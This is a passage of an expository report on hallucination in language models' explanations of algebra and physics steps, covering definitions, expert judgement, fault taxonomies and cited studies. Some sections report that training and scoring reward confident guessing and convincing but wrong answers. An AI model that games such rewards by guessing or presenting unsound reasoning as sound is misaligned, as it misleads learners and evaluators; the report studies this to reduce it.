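# Hallucination in language models' explanations of reasoning tasks: definition, detection by experts and reduction by prompting

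## How language models come to explain reasoning steps

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, and people use it, mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft letters, write software, solve equations and explain the solutions. The explanations nearly always read well, but some are false, incoherent or irrelevant. Researchers call such output hallucination.

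Explanations of reasoning steps are hard to check. A pupil who asks why one adds 6 to both sides of an equation usually cannot judge the answer, and often there is no document to compare it with. This raises three questions. What makes such an explanation a hallucination? How do teachers, physicists and mathematicians recognise one? Can changing the prompt, especially by adding short statements about the subject's concepts, such as a definition of "coefficient", make hallucinated explanations rarer?

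### One token at a time

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023), an introduction for physics teachers, illustrates this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After the words "In physics, force is", the noun "interaction" was far more probable than any other. After "In law, force is", the most probable was "power", by a smaller margin. A program that always picks the most probable token writes the same text every time. Chatbots usually add some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same question can get a good explanation on one try and a bad one on the next.

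The probabilities come from training. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes the standard method, which adjusts the model's parameters to lower a penalty. For each word of the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. It is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. Training aims at a plausible continuation, as Hanada points out, and when the model has no basis for a right answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident. But most textbooks get their algebra right, so a model that predicts them well will mostly get its algebra right too.

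In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that errors arise from fitting any model to the distribution of language, whatever its architecture. They think it is a mistake to blame the word-by-word procedure itself, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. The errors then persist because most tests of models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than not answering.

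A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Developers therefore train it further on sample instructions with good responses, and on human judgements about which of two responses is better. This makes the model far more useful, but it also rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. Hanada notes that a wrong but convincing answer can earn a high rating.

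More recent "reasoning models" go through another stage, in which developers give them problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version of this stage. The model wrote its reasoning and then its answer, and it earned a reward for a correct answer in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem. Under this reward, however, the reasoning matters only if it helps the model reach the correct answer. After all this training, a model can therefore still write a fluent but unsound justification.

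### Prompts, demonstrations and chains of thought

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it replies: the question, any instructions, and any examples. An example of a completed task in the prompt is a demonstration. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls it an "exemplar".

*Assertion Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (Shahriar, Matsuda and Ramos, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 explained steps in school algebra. The prompt held eight demonstrations, each pairing an input with an explanation, and three of them had incorrect steps. After these came a new equation and step, with the explanation left blank for the model to fill in. In one demonstration, the input is an equation, j - 6 = -9; a step that a student might take, "add 6"; and the information that the step is correct. The output is this explanation: the goal is to get j alone, and the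 equation subtracts 6 from j; the opposite of -6 is +6, so one adds 6 to both sides and gets j - 6 + 6 = -9 + 6.

A prompt with several demonstrations is called few-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made the term standard. In that paper, "one-shot" means a single demonstration and "zero-shot" means an instruction with none. The model's parameters don't change in any of these settings. The demonstrations are only part of the text that the model continues, so they have no effect on the next user's conversation.

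A model picks up form, among other things, from a demonstration. With the pair above in its prompt, it will very probably begin with the goal of isolating the variable. Suppose it then continues with this invented sentence: "-9 is less than -6, and both sides must grow before j can stand alone, so we add 6." The tone is right, adding 6 is the correct step, and the next line still gives j = -3, but the reason given for adding 6 is nonsense.

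Demonstrations can also show the steps leading to an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer a "chain of thought". In their best-known example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 after a demonstration that gave only an answer. When the demonstration showed the steps before the answer, the model wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. For the equation above, the chain would be to add 6 to both sides, giving j = -9 + 6, so j = -3.

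A chain of reasoning improved accuracy only when it came before the answer. When Wei and colleagues put it after the answer, where explanations usually go, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. They also saw gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote "fluent but illogical" chains. That size limit no longer holds. Reasoning models now write long chains without any demonstration, because their training rewarded the answers that such chains lead to.

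### Answer, derivation, explanation

Three similar requests about the equation j - 6 = -9 call for different responses. "What is j?" calls for an answer, -3. "Solve for j and show your working" calls for a derivation, the steps meant to establish the answer. "My classmate added 6 to both sides; was that right, and why?" calls for an explanation, a statement of why a step or an answer is right or wrong. Shahriar and colleagues want an explanation to be logically correct, be relevant to the step in question, name the important concepts, and use them with real comprehension.

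A program can mark a final answer by comparing it with the right number, but somebody has to read the lines of a derivation. Hanada reproduces a model's solution to a problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, in which five steps lead correctly to 5x = 6x - 14 and the sixth concludes that x = 7 instead of 14. The wrong answer reveals the error in this case, but Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can also reach a right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs.

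They addressed this by rewarding the proof itself. They trained a second model, a verifier, to find faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, then used those scores to train the model that writes the proofs. With a large amount of computation per problem, the trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. So newer models can produce sound derivations of hard results, at least when their training rewards soundness.

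The verifier is the more instructive half of this work because it has to explain what is wrong with reasoning it did not produce. At first, training rewarded it for matching human experts' scores. Shao and colleagues saw that the verifier could give a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaw, so they added another model to check whether the alleged faults existed. As graded by that model, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of its scores did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

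A model commenting on a student's step can accept a wrong step or reject a correct one. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, calls these a "missed error" and a "false error". In the first, the student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot congratulates them. In the second, the chatbot rejects a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer. A model can also give a correct answer with too little explanation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that this often happened in early experiments that rewarded only accuracy. The developers then added a reward that rises with the length of the final solution, which makes the model explain more but does not make its reasoning more sound.

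### What a wrong explanation does to a learner

Students can check their answers against an answer key, but this doesn't reveal faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and they may use the same reasoning on the next problem.

In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined GPT-4's individual feedback on each exercise of a mock statistics exam that 70 students in Munich took in January 2024. About 7% of the 2,389 pieces of feedback contained errors, from small technical slips to conceptually misleading explanations, an average of two or three per student. The model dates from 2023, so this rate is weak evidence about current ones. The study is still relevant because most of the feedback explained why a response was right or wrong, and the model made these errors even though its prompt included the lecturers' correct solutions.

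Newer models still have this problem. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports chatbots' results on a 21-question physics test about relative motion. GPT-5.2 confidently gave a wrong answer to one question on every run. On other questions, chatbots reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so a student who asked one to justify a correct answer could receive a plausible explanation that gets the physics wrong. However, many of the hard questions relied on hand-drawn diagrams, and misreading them accounted for part of the failure.

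In the tutoring experiment of *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), neither generic explanations nor explanations of each student's own errors reliably improved learning more than just showing the correct answer. A chatbot that stepped in after each error and guided the student back to the correct response did improve learning. But that kind of tutoring also requires the model to judge the student's steps correctly, perhaps several times in one exchange.

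### Why algebra and physics differ from recalling facts

The familiar examples of hallucination are invented facts. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out by reasoning, and a reader who doubts the answer has to look it up. Under their theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first training.

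In May 2023, Polverini and Gregorcic asked ChatGPT-4 which of two bodies with different masses but the same kinetic energy has the larger momentum. The heavier one does, but ChatGPT-4 got this wrong in four of eight tries. In the wrong reply they print, the formulas for kinetic energy (½mv²) and momentum (mv) are correct, and so is the inference that the lighter body must be moving faster. The error is the conclusion that the lighter body's extra speed more than makes up for its smaller mass, on the grounds that energy grows with the square of the speed and momentum only with the speed.

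The reverse is true. A 4 kg body at 2 m/s and a 1 kg body at 4 m/s both have 8 joules of kinetic energy, but their momenta are 8 and 4 kg·m/s. Momentum is √(2mK), where K is the kinetic energy, so at equal energy it grows with mass. Every fact in the reply agrees with the textbooks. The error is in one "because", and a reader has to redo the step to find it. Polverini and Gregorcic suspect that such errors of logic are harder to spot than a wrong value for a well-known constant. That version of ChatGPT-4 is long out of date, so the example shows the kind of error but not how often it occurs today.

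## What "hallucination" means when there is no source text to check

ChatGPT-4's reply about momentum used the right formulas, and only the reason it gave was wrong. Whether that reply counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023 and collected 333 definitions, with little agreement on even the main characteristics. The best-known definitions come from tasks in which a model works from a document or recalls a fact, but explaining why one adds 6 to both sides of an equation involves neither.

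### Unfaithful to what?

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the document did not support, even a true one. In a 2023 survey, Ji and colleagues combined these uses: a model's output is a hallucination if it is "nonsensical" or if it is not faithful to the source that the model was given. Hallucinations are called intrinsic if they contradict the source and extrinsic if they cannot be verified from it. If an article reports that a company missed its forecasts, a claim in the summary that the company beat them is an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about the chief executive's age, which the article never mentions, is an extrinsic hallucination even if the age is right.

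A model might be asked to explain the step "add 6" in solving the equation j - 6 = -9. If its explanation begins "the equation adds 6 to j", that is an intrinsic hallucination, because the equation subtracts 6. But a good explanation has to mention that +6 is the opposite of -6, or that adding the same number to both sides keeps them equal, and neither statement is in the equation. Read literally, the definition makes both of them extrinsic hallucinations, the same label it gives to the false, made-up claim that both sides have to grow before j can stand alone.

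One could define the source more broadly to include everything that follows from the equation by the rules of algebra. The good reason would then be faithful to the source, but checking the explanation against the source would require doing the algebra. The bad reason might count as "nonsensical", but only to a reader who already knows it is wrong.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations differently, into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the output's own logic, so this category can include reasoning errors. In their example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly gets 2x = 8, but then divides both sides by 2 and gets x = 3. They classify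 this error as a logical inconsistency, which is a type of faithfulness hallucination.

But "8 divided by 2 is 3" is also false arithmetic, so the same line could equally be classed as a factual contradiction. "Inconsistent" is hard to apply, too. The momentum reply's conclusion contradicts its own formulas, but only someone who combines ½mv² and mv into √(2mK) will see it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) blurs the categories further by describing intrinsic hallucinations both as contradictions of the input and as logical inconsistencies within the output.

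Liu and colleagues define hallucination without requiring a fixed source text. They want anyone who uses the word to state a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources of information. An output is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in the reference world. A claim that nobody can settle is "unknown" and does not count. In their chess example, which is close to algebra, a model writes that White can capture the black queen in one move when a pawn is in the way. The position and the rules of chess show that this is false, even though no document contradicts it. Claims about j - 6 = -9 can likewise be checked against the equation and the rules of algebra.

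This handles inferred truth much better than a definition tied to a document. It also shows that we have to choose whether algebra or the prompt takes priority when they conflict. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the prompt given to GPT-3 labeled each step as correct or incorrect. If a label were wrong, an explanation that agreed with it would be a hallucination only if algebra took priority.

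The verdict still depends on which claims a checker extracts from the text, and Liu and colleagues leave that to whoever designs the test. Suppose the invented nonsense is shortened to "-9 is less than -6, so we add 6". The comparison is true and the step is correct, so a checker who lists only those two claims finds nothing wrong. The error is in the word "so", which implies that the comparison is the reason for adding 6, and the checker has to list that claim separately.

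### The judgement of a capable expert

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement that a model makes without qualifying language and that a human expert able to assess it judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Qualifying language is wording such as "could be a sign of", which warns the reader that the statement may not be true. A factually incorrect statement either contradicts known facts or relies on made-up ones. Incoherent text reads well, but its parts do not fit together logically.

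Their example of incoherence comes from a reasoning task. They asked a model to solve a statistics test they had set, and one solution went in a loop without getting closer to a conclusion. Another used theorems that the course had not covered. They count that as incoherent too, although a statistician might call it correct but unsuitable for the class.

This definition suits explanations because an expert can check an inference as well as a fact. A mathematics teacher would reject the rule about both sides growing at once, and a physicist would reject the momentum reply after redoing the step. The word "unverified" is harder to apply, because Norman and colleagues use it for a statement that cites no source, or cites one too weak to settle the matter. That makes sense for voting rules, one of the two fields in which they tried their method (the other was medicine). But a teacher who explains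 why one adds 6 cites no source, so nearly every ordinary explanation in algebra would again be a hallucination. An expert verifies a step in algebra by working it through. The condition becomes usable if "unverified" means that the expert looked for support for the step and found none.

### Plausible errors that training and scoring reward

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) avoid the definitional disputes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. They divide all plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and define a hallucination as a plausible text that contains at least one falsehood. They then ask how often a model will write errors if it has learned from valid texts alone.

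Their method is to compare writing with recognising. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. A language model can serve as the judge: a text passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of items that this judge gets wrong, and |V| the number of valid texts. Kalai and colleagues prove that

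error rate in writing ≥ 2m - |V|/|E| - δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often texts above the cut-off occur in the training distribution and how often the model generates them. Ordinary training on text keeps this gap small, because if the gap were large, simply rescaling those probabilities would lower the training penalty.

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the judge wrongly passes. Each made up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The judge also wrongly rejects valid texts whose probability falls below the cut-off. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. If there are few valid texts compared with errors, their low probabilities add up to less than that share of the model's output, and errors make up the rest.

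A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the judge gets 10% of the items wrong and the model is well calibrated, the model will give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

The proof covers faulty inference as well as missing facts, because it does not depend on why valid texts and errors are hard to tell apart. Sometimes the model represents the problem badly. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the prompt, so no fact was missing, but such models typically receive the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one D. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes a related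 failure in longer chains of thought, where a model has the relevant knowledge but the preceding text leads it to write something false. It reports that such cases are very common among the hallucinations of reasoning models.

However, the bound is much weaker for explanations, because a question about a birthday has one right answer, while there are many good ways to explain why one adds 6. If good explanations were as numerous as plausible bad ones, |V|/|E| would be 1 and the bound would fall to about zero, because m cannot be much above one half. Nobody has counted the good and bad explanations, so the actual ratio is unknown. Algebra also follows rules that a model can learn, so the theory gives little reason to expect many errors there. The theory allows for false explanations but doesn't predict how often they will occur. The bound also applies to models just after pretraining, and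 later training can change their calibration.

The other half of the argument is that errors survive that later training because tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour guessing. The *Nature* article compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain when its two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check. But when each error lost one point, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

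"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a mistake costs t/(1 - t) points and an abstention scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess made with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 - 0.4 × 3 = -0.6 points, compared with 0.6 under plain accuracy scoring.

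All this concerns answers, and abstaining does not help a pupil who knows that adding 6 is right and wants to know why. The incentive account applies less directly to explanations, through training on final answers, which, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, overlooks the steps in between. Such training does not penalize a bad reason, whereas tests reward a guessed birthday.

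### Wrong answers given with doubt

Norman and colleagues exempt statements with qualifying language from their definition of hallucination, and a 2026 competition used a similar exemption in its labels. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which thirteen teams built systems to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers to factual questions. In one of the two datasets, a fabricated claim stated as fact was labelled a hallucination, but a wrong answer that came with hesitation or an "I don't know" was labelled only an error. Human annotators applied this distinction consistently, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement between two raters beyond chance) of at least 0.94 for each of the 17 models whose answers they labelled.

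The other dataset had a stricter rule: one incorrect supporting claim makes the whole response a hallucination, even if its main conclusion is right. This rule matters more for explanations than the exemption for doubt, because it counts a response with the correct answer "j = -3" as a hallucination if the reason given is false. The organisers combined the two datasets for training in part of the competition, so some detectors learned from labels based on different definitions.

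Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that whether a model expresses doubt should determine whether its error counts as a hallucination. They consider confident errors more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check them. Among recent papers with "hallucination" in the title, they found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work did so.

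One test divides confident errors into two kinds. The tester rewords the question about ten times without adding hints, and may also vary the instructions or the randomness of the sampling. If the model answers any version correctly, it had access to the knowledge and the error is a "semantic illusion". If it answers none correctly, the error is a "confabulation", unless the model expresses doubt in some version, in which case the error is not a hallucination. Kim and colleagues tried this on trivia questions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the wrongly answered questions, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%.

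The evidence for explanations is indirect but suggestive. ChatGPT-4 answered the momentum question correctly in four of eight tries, so by this test its wrong answers were semantic illusions. The invitation to express doubt had little effect on such errors.

The exemption also has an odd effect on explanations. If a model writes, "I may be wrong, but both sides must grow before j can stand alone, so we add 6," the mistake counts as an error but not a hallucination. The disclaimer gives the pupil a useful warning but doesn't help them find the faulty part. A model that opened every reply with the same disclaimer would never hallucinate under this definition. The exemption makes sense only if the doubt is attached to the doubtful claim. Liu and colleagues ask for something similar when they insist on distinguishing "X is likely true" from "X is true".

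### Is every false step a hallucination?

Some writers use the word for any wrong output. Cossio reports a formal definition from *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a paper by Xu and colleagues, under which a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input for which its output differs from the one correct output. Applied to derivations, the idea behind this definition gives a short argument:

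1. Every input has one correct output.
2. An output that differs from the correct one is a hallucination.
3. Each step of a derivation is an output, and its input is the problem together with the steps so far.
4. A false step differs from the correct output.
5. Therefore every false step is a hallucination.

A step can have several correct explanations. A teacher can justify adding 6 by talking about opposites or about a pair of balanced scales. The premise that there is one correct output is therefore false for explanations, but the argument still holds if the premise allows a set of correct outputs.

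The serious objection to calling any departure from correctness a hallucination is that the word then means no more than "mistake". Huang and colleagues discuss a model's wrong answer to 2x + 3 = 11. Their table gives that answer as x = 3, but their text gives it as x = 4, which is the right answer. This is a misprint, and we would learn nothing more by calling it a hallucination. The broad sense also produces strange results. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By their definition it never hallucinates, but by Xu and colleagues' definition it does so constantly, since "I don't know" is not the correct output. Xu and colleagues prove that hallucination in their sense is inevitable, but they do it by constructing a function that disagrees somewhere with every model on a list, and that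 function need not have anything to do with school algebra.

Researchers who study computer code have tried to distinguish hallucinations from mistakes. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao et al., 2025) classifies writing "pritn" for "print" as a mistake, and confidently calling a function that the library does not contain as a hallucination. But it also classifies wrong logic and incorrect answers as mistakes, so the momentum reply and most other faulty reasoning would not count as hallucinations.

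*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) distinguishes errors from hallucinations differently. An error is a defect in a program that is otherwise grounded, such as a sorting routine with one wrong boundary. A hallucination brings in something that does not exist or cannot hold, such as a made-up method called "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring". Under this definition, x = 3 is an error because dividing by 2 was the right move and only one number needs changing, while the rule that both sides must grow is a hallucination because algebra has no such rule.

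*Refusing the Impossible* also counts a claim as a hallucination if it contradicts a theorem. This test is useful for code, but in mathematics every false statement contradicts a theorem, even "8 divided by 2 is 3", so the test cannot separate hallucinations from other false statements. A defender of the broad sense can fairly point this out.

The error in "8 divided by 2 is 3" still differs from the one in "both sides must grow", because the first is a miscalculation within a sound method and the second is a false reason. A pupil who accepts the false reason has a rule that will fail on the next equation, rather than just one wrong number. Liu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between false beliefs and poor plans. A model that subtracts 6 from both sides of j - 6 = -9 gets j - 12 = -15, which follows from the equation but doesn't help solve it. In their view, the model has hallucinated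 only if it also claims that this step isolates j.

### The dispute over the word

Many people dislike the term "hallucination" altogether. Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Østergaard and colleagues raised in a psychiatric journal. The first is that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, whereas a language model perceives nothing and its errors come from its data and prompts. The second is that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, by linking it to a software fault. In computer vision around 2000, the word had a positive sense and described programs that usefully added pixels to blurred images.

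"Confabulation" is the most popular clinical substitute. Patients who confabulate fill gaps in memory with false stories, confidently and without meaning to deceive, which resembles a model supplying a made-up reason. Maleki and colleagues object that this word is also linked to mental illness. It also implies a gap in knowledge, which is why Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that no rewording corrects. The momentum reply was not missing any knowledge. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", but that word suits an invented birthday better than a bad inference. Østergaard and colleagues suggest using the names of fallacies, such as "false analogy" and "hasty generalization". A hasty generalization is too strong a claim based on too little data, so it does not describe the momentum reply either. Their plainer phrase, an inference that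 does not follow from the premises, fits a faulty "because" much better. None of these terms has displaced "hallucination", which Liu and colleagues consider too entrenched to replace.

### A working sense for explanations

In the rest of this report, a hallucinated explanation is one that a model presents as sound but that a competent expert would find false, incoherent or unsupported. Like the definition from Norman and colleagues, this one relies on an expert's judgment, but it does not require citations. A claim is unsupported if the expert can find no valid reasoning that leads to it from the problem. An explanation that gives a false reason still counts as hallucinated when the final answer is right. If the model clearly expresses doubt about the part that is wrong, the explanation does not count.

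In this sense, an explanation can avoid hallucination without process faithfulness, which is agreement between the explanation and the computation by which the model reached its answer. Some researchers do require faithfulness. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) counts an explanation as hallucinated if it scores high for plausibility and low for faithfulness. Under that definition, a good explanation of why one adds 6 could count as hallucinated if the model had found the step in some other way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats hallucination and unfaithfulness as separate failures. In any case, a teacher checking the algebra has no access to the computation.

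Experts may disagree on whether an explanation that is entirely true but irrelevant is unsupported or just unhelpful. The definition also does not specify how much a small error should count in a long and otherwise sound explanation, or how to treat an explanation that expresses doubt about the wrong line. It also assumes that competent experts would reach the same verdict.

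## The faults an explanation of a derivation can have

Two experts can both reject an explanation but disagree about what is wrong with it, for example when one objects to a number and the other to an inference. Naming each kind of fault makes their objections easier to compare. Most faults in explanations of algebra and physics derivations fall into seven kinds: a false statement, a misreading of the problem, a calculation slip, an invalid inference, a self-contradiction, an invented rule, and a true but irrelevant statement.

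### Telling the faults apart

A false statement is wrong in any problem. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* gives the example (a + b)² = a² + b², which would make 4 equal 2 when a and b are both 1. A misreading gets a detail of the given problem wrong, as when the question gives AB = 3 and the model writes AB = 5. Since AB = 5 is possible in geometry, a reader finds the error by checking the question.

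In a calculation slip, the model chooses the right operation but carries it out incorrectly. In another example from the same paper, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base correctly listed all eleven proper divisors of 220, then gave their sum as 304 instead of 284. A wrong sum is also a false statement, but unlike a false formula, it affects only one answer. A false statement does not prove that the model lacks the fact. In nearly 70% of the faulty solutions by two related models, the model made a factual mistake that it did not repeat when asked about that point separately.

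An invalid inference can consist entirely of true statements. In "7 is odd, so 7 is prime", the premise and conclusion are both true, but the inference is invalid because 9 is odd and not prime. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, tested models on 57 physics problems, from undergraduate exercises to steps in research, and describe a more advanced case. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini derived an approximate formula by assuming that a number b was much smaller than 1, then used the formula with b = 1.

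A self-contradiction consists of two statements that cannot both be true. Huang and colleagues note that it can occur between two steps or between the steps and the final answer. A contradiction guarantees that something in the text is false, whereas the conclusion of an invalid inference may still be true. Readers can also see a contradiction without consulting another source. GPT-3 produced one in the algebra experiment by Shahriar and colleagues. Explaining a step for 10 = -6 - 4y, it wrote that one must add 4y, then gave 10 + 6 = -6 - 4y + 4y. This adds 6 to the left side but 4y to the right, where the y terms cancel, leaving 16 = -6.

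An invented rule is a general principle that the model uses to justify a step but that does not exist in the subject. It is easy to confuse with a misremembered fact. For example, the model QwQ gave two standard coefficients for combining angular momenta in quantum mechanics as √(2/3) and √(1/3), when the right values are -1/√2 and 1/√2. Its values pass the usual check that the squares add up to 1, but a reader can still correct them from a table. An invented rule has no correct version to look up. Applying a real theorem where its conditions fail is a third kind of fault, an error of inference.

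A true but irrelevant statement needs deleting rather than correcting. It is only clutter if the explanation still gives a complete reason without it. If it took the place of the reason, the explanation is unsupported, even though every sentence in it is true.

### How published schemes divide the same ground

Researchers have drawn up many lists like this one, often to train models or to find out where models go wrong. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) lists six types of fault and calls them all hallucinations, including plain calculation errors. It classes calculation errors as extrinsic because checking them takes a tool or other outside information.

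Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, use the term "reasoning errors" instead. They examined 583 problems from MATH, a benchmark of school and early university mathematics, on which Llama-3.3-70B's answer did not match the reference. They sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes, and one problem could fall into several. The most common error, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem whose conditions did not hold or mishandling its conclusion. They also found 61 wrong calculations, 57 invalid implications and 53 ignored conditions, but only 19 misremembered theorems or formulas. This 2024 model therefore misused true rules far more often than it recalled false ones. The counts exclude faults in derivations whose answers matched the reference. In 15 cases, the reference was wrong or the model's answer was correct despite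 the mismatch.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives human annotators a rubric for marking the exact words at fault. The table matches the seven faults to the three schemes, though some of the matches are a matter of judgement.

| Fault | Li and colleagues | Yoshida and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | factual inconsistency | misremembered theorem, confused concepts | unsupported factual claim |
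| Misreading | context inconsistency | problem understanding error | unsupported factual claim |
| Calculation slip | calculation error | arithmetic or algebraic error | incorrect operation or result |
| Invalid inference | no clear match | incorrect implication, inappropriate theorem | invalid inference |
| Self-contradiction | logical inconsistency | no class of its own | no class of its own |
| Invented rule | factual inconsistency or fabrication | misremembered theorem, at a stretch | unsupported claim or invalid inference |
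| True but irrelevant | none | none | not marked if valid |

Invented rules fit the published categories worst. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) has a "false rule" category, but it also includes missing steps and misapplied operations. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) classes the use of a wrong theorem or definition as a "conceptual error" and an unsupported inference as a "reasoning error", so an annotator could defend either label for an invented rule.

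The schemes differ on whether irrelevant or redundant steps are errors. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) counts both. Irrelevant steps made up about 12% of the errors it found in GPT-4o-mini's failed solutions, 6% in Gemini 2.0 Flash's and none in DeepSeek's. Min and colleagues tell annotators not to mark a step that is redundant but valid. The difference makes sense because a teacher may well object to a harmless aside that a detector of false text should ignore.

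The number of faults in an explanation also depends on whether errors caused by an earlier mistake are counted separately. Suppose a model miscalculates in its second line and reasons correctly from there to a wrong answer. Under one of Min and colleagues' rules, annotators mark both an error and a further error that it causes. Under a later rule, they mark the later step only if it adds an independent error. Two careful annotators could therefore follow the rubric and count different numbers of faults.

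All these lists work best on single statements or pairs of them. *ROSCOE* (2022), an early scheme with nine types of error, checked whether each step agreed with earlier ones and contributed to the conclusion. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that such schemes overlook the structure of the whole chain. It finds that incorrect chains more often proceed linearly without a plan, or merge many earlier results in a single step. A reader may find nothing wrong with any single line of such a chain and still have no good reason to believe the conclusion.

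### Explanations of school algebra, checked line by line

Shahriar and colleagues print GPT-3's explanations for five test items. Each item has an equation, a student's step and a label marking the step correct or incorrect. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and they picked these items to illustrate a contrast between prompts, so the examples show what faults look like but not how common they are.

An explanation can give the right reason for a step but carry out the step incorrectly. For the equation 10 = -6 - 4y and the correct step "add 6", GPT-3 explained that the opposite of -6 is +6, so one must add 6, and gave the result as 10 + 6 = -4y + 6. The right-hand side should be -4y, because the -6 and +6 cancel. GPT-3 deleted the -6 but kept the +6, which amounts to adding 6 on the left and 12 on the right. This changes the solution from y = -4 to y = -2.5.

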